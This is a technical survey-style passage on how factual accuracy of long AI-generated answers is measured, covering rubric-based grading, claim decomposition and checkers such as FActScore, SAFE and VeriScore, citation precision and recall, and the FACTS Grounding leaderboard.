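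### Errors that no criterion mentions

A rubric can reveal an error only if its author wrote a criterion that the error affects. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting one medical error in an otherwise unchanged answer and grading both versions with the same rubric. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially the same.

The main measure is the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599. Ties were the most common result, and the original won most of the time for only three of 13 types of error. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs, two reviewers to each, and concluded in 80.3% of their reviews that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed unanimously that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could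 do so, yet these were among the errors that the rubrics detected least well.

The original answers came from OpenAI's o3 and may have contained their own mistakes. But each pair differed only in the planted error, so a tie still means the rubric missed it. A physician writing criteria for a question about headaches can ask for a warning about emergency symptoms, but can't list every wrong dose a model might mention in passing.

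### Length and the noise ceiling

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so OpenAI now adjusts its health scores for length. On HealthBench, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This put GPT-6 Astra, whose answers were shorter, ahead of GPT-5.5. Astra's score rose from 56.9 to 58.3, while GPT-5.5's fell from 58.4 to 56.5. The adjustment removes an incentive to pad answers, but it adds as many points to a short answer with a wrong dose as to an equally short correct one.

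OpenAI warns in the same document that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where differences between scores mostly reflect inconsistent marking rather than the quality of the answers. It gives no figure for the ceiling, but the five models in its comparison span only 2.5 points after the adjustment. The points missing from a score of 58 out of 100 may depend on criteria that physicians themselves disagree about, so there may be less room for improvement than the score suggests.

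OpenAI recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, on which the same five models span 12.9 points. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench Professional*, built it from conversations that physicians had with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The test has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and Hicks and colleagues deliberately favored ones that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models. They also had physicians with matching specialties answer every case, with web access and no time limit, and GPT-5.4 in the clinician version of ChatGPT outscored those physicians.

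That result means that the model's answers did better on the criteria the physicians had written. It doesn't show that the answers contained fewer errors, because the newer test was even worse than the old one at detecting the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted. It scored close to chance, perhaps because it averages about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for the older test. OpenAI prefers the newer test because gains on it have better predicted gains on other, unpublished tests, but a test that tracks a model's general progress well can still miss a dangerous mistake.

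### Why agreement is not accuracy

If two raters disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them is wrong, so their combined error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If physicians disagree on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, and every case has a right verdict, at least about 11% of their verdicts must be wrong. The error rate could be higher, because raters who agree may have made the same mistake.

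Suppose two raters each judge 60.8% of claims correctly, as Huang and colleagues' students did. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 52% of claims, and 29% of their shared verdicts are wrong. If one copies the other, they agree on every claim, and 39% of their shared verdicts are wrong. Choosing raters by agreement alone would therefore favor the pair that copied, even though their shared verdicts are wrong more often.

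In the trials that preceded the DeepFact study, second annotators whose specialty did not quite match the report often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Raters can also reach the same wrong verdict independently, for example when crowdworkers all trust the confident tone of a false answer.

Hidden claims with known answers can expose mistakes that raters share, at least the kinds that researchers think to plant. In the first DeepFact audit, the student and the challenger were both wrong about 16 of the 143 hidden claims, and all 16 verdicts stayed wrong because there was no dispute to resolve. The test set also contains 478 claims without known answers, where nobody can count how often this happened.

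## Checking long answers claim by claim

To check an answer claim by claim, a program splits it into separate claims, looks for evidence about each one, and counts how many the evidence supports. Because the claims come from the answer itself, this method covers facts that a stored reference or a rubric leaves out. A stored reference covers only the facts someone wrote down in advance, and a rubric misses a wrong dose if none of its criteria mentions doses.

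Most systems follow roughly the same six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims short enough to judge one at a time.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "It replaced a ferry" becomes "The Marrow Bridge replaced a ferry."
3. Drop whatever nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and jokes.
4. Search for evidence about each remaining claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web.
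5. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict, usually "supported" or "unsupported".
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

A language model usually does everything except the search. Errors carry over from one step to the next. For example, if step 2 leaves the pronoun "it" in a claim, the search in step 4 will probably find nothing useful.

### FActScore and the biography test

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the basic method. The researchers asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Judging whole sentences would have been too crude, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Freelancers therefore divided each biography into "atomic facts", short statements containing one piece of information each. A biography contained 26 to 41 of them on average, depending on the system.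 Other freelancers removed the irrelevant ones and checked the rest against English Wikipedia. If an answer contains n claims and the source supports S of them, then:

factual precision = S / n

A system's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in a biography, which a test of one-line answers could not have shown.

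The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions fairly well. The formula also doesn't count refusals or omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in a later comparison, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

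Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. The best variant for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score. This is weak evidence that the checker judges individual claims correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Tossing a coin for every claim would give 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's human score of 42.5%. ChatGPT was better than a small Llama model at checking individual claims, but its totals were often less accurate because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting unsupported claims. A checker that ranks models well may therefore be poor at finding the false statements in one answer.

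### SAFE and its comparison with crowd workers

In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague ones, discards irrelevant ones, then searches for evidence about each remaining claim and gives a verdict. According to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a single claim can require 13 calls to a model or search engine: two to prepare the claim, five to write queries, five to run them, and one for the verdict. Wei and colleagues also released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, written by GPT-4 to elicit long answers.

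The researchers tested SAFE against the freelancers' verdicts from the biography study on about 16,000 facts. SAFE agreed with the freelancers 72% of the time. When the researchers re-judged a random sample of 100 disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76 of them. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the freelancers.

The freelancers were a weak baseline. They earned $15 to $25 an hour and worked from Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web. Some of SAFE's wins may reflect better access to evidence rather than better judgment. A professional fact-checker with enough time and a free choice of sources would be much harder to beat. Like the later recheck of SciFact, the re-judging covered only disagreements, so it missed any mistakes that SAFE and the freelancers shared.

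### How F1@K rewards length

SAFE's scoring rule, F1@K, includes recall so that a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. Like CitizenQuery-UK's score, it is the harmonic mean of precision (S / n) and recall (S / K, capped at 1), but K is a target number of supported claims rather than the number of facts in a stored answer. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

Suppose a short answer makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and a long answer makes 40, 28 of them supported. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the same rule and sets K at 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations and at 32 for LongFact. The table shows the scores of both answers at each value of K.

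| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 16 of 20 | 28 of 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 70% |
| F1@11 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| F1@32 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The short answer wins when K is 11 but loses when K is 32, where its recall is only 50% even though the answer is the same.

While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (n + K). As with SimpleQA's F1 score, adding a claim then raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 0.62, so it would gain on average from any extra claim with more than about a 31% chance of being supported. Once S reaches K, an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. F1@K therefore rewards padding a short answer with doubtful claims, but only until the answer has K supported claims.

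Song and colleagues set K at the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers to a type of prompt. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a lower target. Under either rule, adding several models that write long answers can raise K and lower the scores of models that write short ones. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 out of 100 on VeriScore, while a later version averaged 8.6 sentences and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

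### How the split changes the score

Precision also depends on how the evaluator divides the text. Take the earlier answer about the invented Marrow Bridge, written as two sentences: "The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Ada Lindqvist. It replaced a ferry and was the longest in the country at the time." Only the claim about length is false. Even a perfect checker would give this answer three different scores, depending on how it is divided.

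| Split | Pieces | True pieces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| One claim each for date, designer, ferry and length | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| As finely as possible | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The finest split adds the claims that the Marrow Bridge is a bridge, that it opened, that it had a designer, and that there was a ferry. These claims are true but add almost no information. The finest split would have lowered the score if it had instead broken the false claim into several false ones.

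Real systems differ even more in how many claims they check. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same set of answers, SAFE checked an average of 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34, and FastFact 17. A typical answer could easily reach a target of 32 supported claims with SAFE's split but could not reach it with FastFact's. Scores from different splitting methods are therefore not comparable, even when the formula is the same. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirms that FActScore changes with the splitting method and warns that a higher score does not indicate a better split. With one method, only 86% of the pieces followed from the original claim, so the checker was grading some statements the model had never made.

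More pieces also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), most of the tests count a passage as supported only if every piece is. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject a fully true passage 15% of the time when the passage has 8 pieces and 37% of the time when it has 23.

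Magomere and colleagues trained a small model to split text in a way that helps the checker reach the right verdict. The table shows its average performance over six tests. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding supported passages and one for finding unsupported ones.

| Splitting method | Average pieces | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8 |
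| Trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp, which splits only when it expects to benefit | 1.7 | 65.9 |

DyDecomp used different underlying models, so the number of pieces may not explain its lower score. Still, the trained splitter scored two points higher than VeriScore's instructions with almost the same number of pieces, which suggests that where an answer is split matters as well as how many pieces it is split into.

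### Keeping the context

Some claims lose meaning when split. One model wrote that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a great martial artist. A checker can confirm that he won and that he had the reputation without learning whether the win contributed to the reputation. Song and colleagues found that claims in explanatory answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 in biographies, and often couldn't be shortened without losing a connection like this.

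ElementCheck keeps sentences whole where it can. It first maps which people, things and dates a sentence connects. If the connections are simple, it judges the sentence as it stands. If they form a long chain or fall into separate groups, it checks each connection, rewrites the unresolved ones as fuller claims, and searches again.

In a test where every sentence went through the detailed check, the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences that the system caught from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences it accepted from 95% to 89%. Simply reading 20 search results instead of 10 reduced the share of unsupported sentences caught to 11%, so what the system searched for evidently mattered more than how many results it read.

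Wang and colleagues also compared the full ElementCheck system with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both had covered. ElementCheck was better at separating supported, refuted and undecided sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 0.571 against VeriScore's 0.518. When the only choice was between supported and unsupported, VeriScore scored 0.744 and ElementCheck 0.738, a difference that could be due to chance. ElementCheck's advantage therefore matters mainly to people who want to know whether an unsupported sentence is false or merely unconfirmed.

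### Claims that nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE try to extract every statement in an answer. This works for biographies, but chatbots also offer analogies, advice and hypothetical examples. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number" as claims to verify. The first can't be checked without knowing the grandfather, and the second raises the answer's score for a trivial truth.

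VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. The model processes each sentence with its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore found 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in short stories, so it seems to skip most fiction.

Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. But their instructions were to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove claims not worth checking, to save time and money. They argue that this step removes verifiable claims too. The 93% is good evidence that VeriScore's extraction is better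 than SAFE's first two steps, but weaker evidence that it is better than the whole system.

### When the search finds nothing

An "unsupported" verdict may mean that the evidence contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or that the search failed to find the right page. In most scores, all three count the same. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model answers against Google search results.

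| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Evidence missing or incomplete | 128 | 40% |
| Evidence on both sides | 7 | 2.2% |

Only 9 of the 144 claims without support, about 6%, conflicted directly with the evidence. If all the supported claims were true and all the contradicted ones false, the share of all claims that were true could be anywhere from 55% to 97%. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results never mentioned the tigers and the era together. The model may have invented the claim, or the evidence may be in a museum catalogue that Google's short extracts don't show.

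Because there were so few contradictions, Song and colleagues merged the last three rows into one "unsupported" category. This simplifies verdicts, but a model can lose points for true statements about obscure subjects. So a 45% unsupported rate is not a 45% hallucination rate, if hallucination means stating something false.

A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence against it when the source would be expected to mention it. One biography listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. Both omissions are good reason to doubt the claim, although they don't prove it false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13, while 7 were missing from pages where they would have been expected.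 Of the other ten, five were subjective, three were raters' errors, one was irrelevant, and one involved a mistake in Wikipedia.

The search method can greatly change the result. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) used the same 183 people and also relied mainly on Wikipedia, but an automatic system retrieved the passages and judged the claims. It found support for only 13% of the claims in GPT-4o-mini's biographies, whereas human checkers three years earlier had found support for 58% of those in ChatGPT's. The two studies tested different models and split the answers into claims differently, but a newer OpenAI model is unlikely to be that much worse at biographies. Much of the gap probably comes from passages the system failed to retrieve. *MedScore* (2025) likewise found that the choice of verification method strongly affected the scores of medical answers.

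One remedy is to report the uncertain cases separately. VERIFY, the checking method in *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), labels each unit of an answer as supported, unsupported or undecidable. Its verdicts correlated more strongly with human evaluations than earlier methods' verdicts did. The researchers used it to find 1,000 prompts from real conversations that often cause models to make factual errors, and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. Precision fell from the easy prompts to the hard ones, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 did no better than one about a sixth of its size.

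### What the answer leaves out

An answer can contain only supported claims and still omit the main point. One biography of Mary I of England had high precision, but it described how she lost her place in the line of succession and not how she regained it, so it never explained how she became queen. F1@K wouldn't identify this gap either, because its recall is based on the number of supported claims, regardless of whether they are the ones the reader needs.

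Measuring recall properly requires a list of facts that the answer should contain. VeriFact compares answers with such lists. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the attempts to repair recall. VeriFact also looks for incomplete or missing facts during extraction, so that a claim keeps the relationships that give it meaning. Its benchmark, FactRBench, takes the reference facts from answers written by strong models and by people. Larger models within a family did better on both precision and recall, but a model with high precision did not always have high recall.

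Jafari and colleagues build the list from retrieved documents instead. A language model extracts facts from the documents, and the system merges duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the system combines them:

importance = α × relevance + β × salience

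weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all the facts

The weights α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Suppose both weights are 1 and a question has three reference facts with importances of 2, 1 and 0.5. An answer that covers only the first has an ordinary recall of 33% but a weighted recall of 57%, because it includes the most important fact.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are substantially better at precision than at recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and for a set of varied writing tasks, but not for LongFact, where three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 38.6% precision and 42.6% recall. These figures depend on which documents the system retrieved. If it misses the best source, it can count a true claim against an answer's precision and fail to count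 an important omission against its recall.

### Giving important claims more weight

A long answer can also score well while getting the question itself wrong. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, a reply might say nine and then add twenty true details about the planets. If every claim counts equally, its precision would be about 95%.

Wanner and colleagues tested this with 6,733 questions. A language model wrote a paragraph in reply to each, then produced one version with the most important piece of information removed and another with it falsified. In one reply, for instance, it changed Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. The researchers then had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, and measured precision on the vital claims alone. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

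| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Replies with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the main answer lowered the ordinary score by 6 points and the vital-claim score by 24. Removing the main answer had almost no effect on either score, as expected, because both measure precision, which covers only what an answer contains. The removal did lower a separate recall measure based on vital facts, from 52.4% to 27.5%.

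The method in the last row reacted most sharply to a false answer, but it also flagged 45% of the unaltered replies. Some of these may have contained real mistakes and others true claims that the sources didn't cover, so it's unclear how many were false alarms. The method also helped much less with open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", where falsification lowered vital-claim precision by only 7 points and FActScore by 5. Many facts in such an answer could reasonably count as vital, and two readers might choose different ones.

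### Checking with fewer searches

Checking every claim separately is expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with commercial models, about $2.60 per answer, before they trained smaller models to do the work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reduced the cost further by searching for evidence one sentence at a time and using a single trained model to extract and verify the claims together.

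EAVer, from 2026, has one model run the whole process as an agent, deciding when to search and what to search for. The model groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found, and uses the note to judge all the claims in the group. Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with earlier systems on answers from the VeriFastScore collection and on FaStFact-Bench, which has claims annotated by people.

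| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, first test | Macro-F1, second test | Unsupported claims accepted, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| FIRE, which searches until it can decide | 37.7 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 48% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 36% |

EAVer beat the strongest earlier system by 2.9 points on the first test and 4.7 on the second, using about a fifth as many searches as the earlier system that searched least. It still accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in the first test and more than a third in the second. The untrained version of the same small model, without a search engine, accepted about 89% in both tests.

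The model's confidence was an imperfect guide to when it needed evidence. On the first test it judged 85% of its high-confidence claims correctly, 67% of its medium-confidence claims and 80% of its low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects lead to vague searches. For example, a search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Claims about obscure names lead to narrower searches with clearer results.

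### Reading whole documents

Search extracts are a particularly poor basis for judging research reports, because the evidence for a claim may be spread across a paper. DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built alongside their study of expert raters, first reads the whole report to understand the claim. It then plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again until it reaches a verdict or runs out of budget.

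On 621 claims from such reports, DeepFact-Eval was right 83.4% of the time and SAFE 55.9%, with both using GPT-4.1. About 60% of the claims were labelled "supported", so a program that accepted every claim would have beaten SAFE. DeepFact-Eval accepted 88% of the supported claims and SAFE only 41%. The published figures imply that both systems wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval's lead therefore came almost entirely from confirming supported claims that SAFE had rejected, often because SAFE's searches had failed.

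The labels may also favor DeepFact-Eval, because some of them reflect its own successful challenges. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a test to the challenger's style of reasoning, and they plan fresh expert audits to correct for this. DeepFact-Eval's lead over SAFE is probably too large for such a bias to explain entirely, but the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

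Reading whole documents costs about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%, which is still 20 points above SAFE's.

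## Grading answers by the evidence they cite

Much of the effort of checking a long answer goes into finding evidence, and the search can easily fail. An older approach is to make the model supply the evidence with its answer. The evaluator then only has to decide whether the source supports the answer, which is usually easier than deciding whether the answer is true. A rater who knows nothing about the Marrow Bridge can still see whether a web page gives 1931 as the bridge's opening date.

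### WebGPT and its raters

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, and save extracts from the pages it read. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer based on the extracts and cited them. Nearly all the training questions came from ELI5, the collection of Reddit questions on which word-overlap scores had failed.

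Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its extracts. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then chose the better answer, giving most weight to whether it contained unsupported information. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. The researchers expected further investigation to be difficult and subjective, so they didn't ask raters to do it. A comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. For most of the project, however, marking each claim was optional in 90% of comparisons, so raters may have reached many verdicts after a less thorough check.

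The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model trained on the raters' choices picked one. Raters who could see the evidence preferred its answers 56% of the time to answers that people had written using the same browser. New raters, who saw the model's answers without references, preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Both figures measure raters' preferences, not how often the answers were true, and Nakano and colleagues found that raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations.

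### GopherCite's exact quotations

A WebGPT rater might have to read several extracts to check one paragraph. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that gave raters less to read. It answered each question with a short claim and one quotation from a page found through Google. Software prevented the model from inventing quotations by restricting its output to text that matched the page word for word, though the quotation could still be irrelevant.

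Raters judged whether each reply was "plausible", meaning that it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. One GopherCite answer was that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. Raters marked it as supported, because the quotation contained exactly that claim, but not plausible.

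Raters found 80% of the best version's answers to 115 short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to 121 questions from ELI5. The researchers also paired the stored correct answers to the factual questions with different kinds of evidence. 83.5% passed with a paragraph chosen by a person, but only 3.5% of the same answers passed with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. The raters were evidently judging the evidence and not just whether they recognised the answer.

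GopherCite could also decline to answer when a model trained on raters' preferences gave its best answer a low score. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of its remaining answers that passed rose above 90% on the factual questions and above 80% on ELI5. But the score predicts whether a rater will find an answer and its quotation convincing, so a false answer with a convincing quotation would still score highly.

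### What counts as support

Rashkin and colleagues turned this kind of judgment into a general standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). It builds on the test described earlier, whether a reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In the full definition, s is attributable to P if a generic reader would agree with that sentence, with a chosen level of confidence, when s is interpreted as of a time t. Without a date, nobody could check "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", because its meaning depends on when it is said.

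Raters also read answers in context. The reply "He was 25 years old" is unclear on its own, so raters first decide whether they can understand it from the conversation. If they can, they judge the full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Some cases remain difficult. For example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader also needs to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and not everyone does.

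### Citation recall and precision

AIS applies to one statement at a time. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used it to score whole answers that contain several citations. They treat each sentence as a statement and expect a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Their two measures are:

citation recall = sentences fully backed by their citations / sentences that need a citation

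citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the total number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their sentence on their own. P is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together but no single one does. Without P, a system would lose points for combining two sources that each contain half of the evidence.

Suppose a chatbot describes the invented Marrow Bridge in three sentences, with four citations.

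| Sentence | Cited source | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Ada Lindqvist. | Newspaper from 1931 | The date only |
| | Biography of Lindqvist | The designer only |
| It replaced a ferry. | Town's web page | Nothing |
| It was the longest in the country at the time. | Town's web page | The whole sentence |

The newspaper and the biography together support the first sentence, and the town's page supports the third, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Of the four citations, one gives full support and two give useful partial support, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The harmonic mean of recall and precision, called citation F1, is 0.71. The answer gets credit for the false claim about the record but loses points for the true claim about the ferry.

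Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated these measures in a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced the raters with a language model trained to recognise when one text follows from another. Recall is defined as before. A citation counts towards precision only if its sentence has full support and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations can.

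ALCE also gives the bridge answer a precision of 75%. But if the chatbot's first sentence also cited a postcard that confirms the date, precision would rise to 4/5, or 80%, under Liu and colleagues' rule and fall to 2/5, or 40%, under ALCE's. It falls under ALCE's rule because the newspaper and the postcard each become unnecessary when the other is cited. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow redundant citations, and they acknowledge that the rule overlooks partial support. Scores from the two rules are therefore not always comparable, though both are called "citation precision".

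In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check four search engines that write cited answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Engines whose answers raters found more useful tended to have a smaller share of supporting citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but the researchers suggest a plausible explanation, which is that engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but often copied text irrelevant to the question.

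ALCE has become the most widely used framework for scoring cited answers. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts 12 studies that adopted it in full.

### FACTS Grounding

A test can avoid the problem of finding sources by supplying the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Google, does this with 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request such as a summary or comparison, and an instruction to use only the document. The model must follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model has learned elsewhere.

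Marking has two stages:

1. Graders decide whether the reply addresses the request. If all of them agree that it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate.
2. Each grader decides whether the prompt, including the document, supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim makes the whole reply inaccurate. The score is the share of accurate replies, averaged over the graders.

The first stage prevents a model from doing well by writing almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question. Disqualifying such replies lowered the original scores by 1% to 5%.

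The original graders were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used three because models rated their own replies 3.23% higher on average than other models' replies.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) combined the test with three others. One asks obscure factual questions that the model must answer without search ("Parametric"), one requires web search, and one asks about images. The overall score is the average of the four. These are some of the published results, which predate today's leading models.

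| Model | Overall | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |

Knowing facts and keeping to a document are evidently different abilities, and the overall average hides the differences between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than half as many of the obscure questions as Gemini 3 Pro, but did about as well on grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on knowledge but far lower on grounding.

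The new version of the grounding test keeps the old prompts but uses two newer graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 replies, of which the raters had accepted 252. The published percentages imply these errors:

| Grader | Ungrounded replies accepted | Grounded replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
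| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

A program that accepted every reply would have found no errors, yet it would have matched the raters on 79% of this sample, more often than either grader did (76% and 72%). If the graders made mistakes at these rates on every model, scores would range from about 42, for a model with an unsupported claim in every reply, to about 78, for a model with perfectly grounded replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 would then be close to the highest possible score.

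But o3 scored below 42, so the graders' error rates probably differ between models. Disqualified replies may also have lowered its score. Large gaps such as the one between o3 and GPT-5 are still informative, but gaps of a few points are much less so, especially since both graders come from companies whose models are on the list.

### Medical references

FACTS Grounding guarantees that the source exists, but a chatbot asked a medical question usually has to find its own sources, and the links it gives may be broken or irrelevant. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests such citations with an automatic pipeline called SourceCheckup. It generates questions like those on medical forums, collects a model's answers and sources, splits the answers into statements, and checks each statement against the sources given. Running it on five leading models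 with 1,200 questions produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

GPT-4 checked whether sources supported the medical statements, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That was higher than the agreement between individual doctors, according to the researchers' own account, published by Stanford University's institute HAI. GPT-4 could therefore apply the standard about as consistently as doctors could, but this doesn't show that the statements were true, because the doctors were also judging only whether a source supported a statement.

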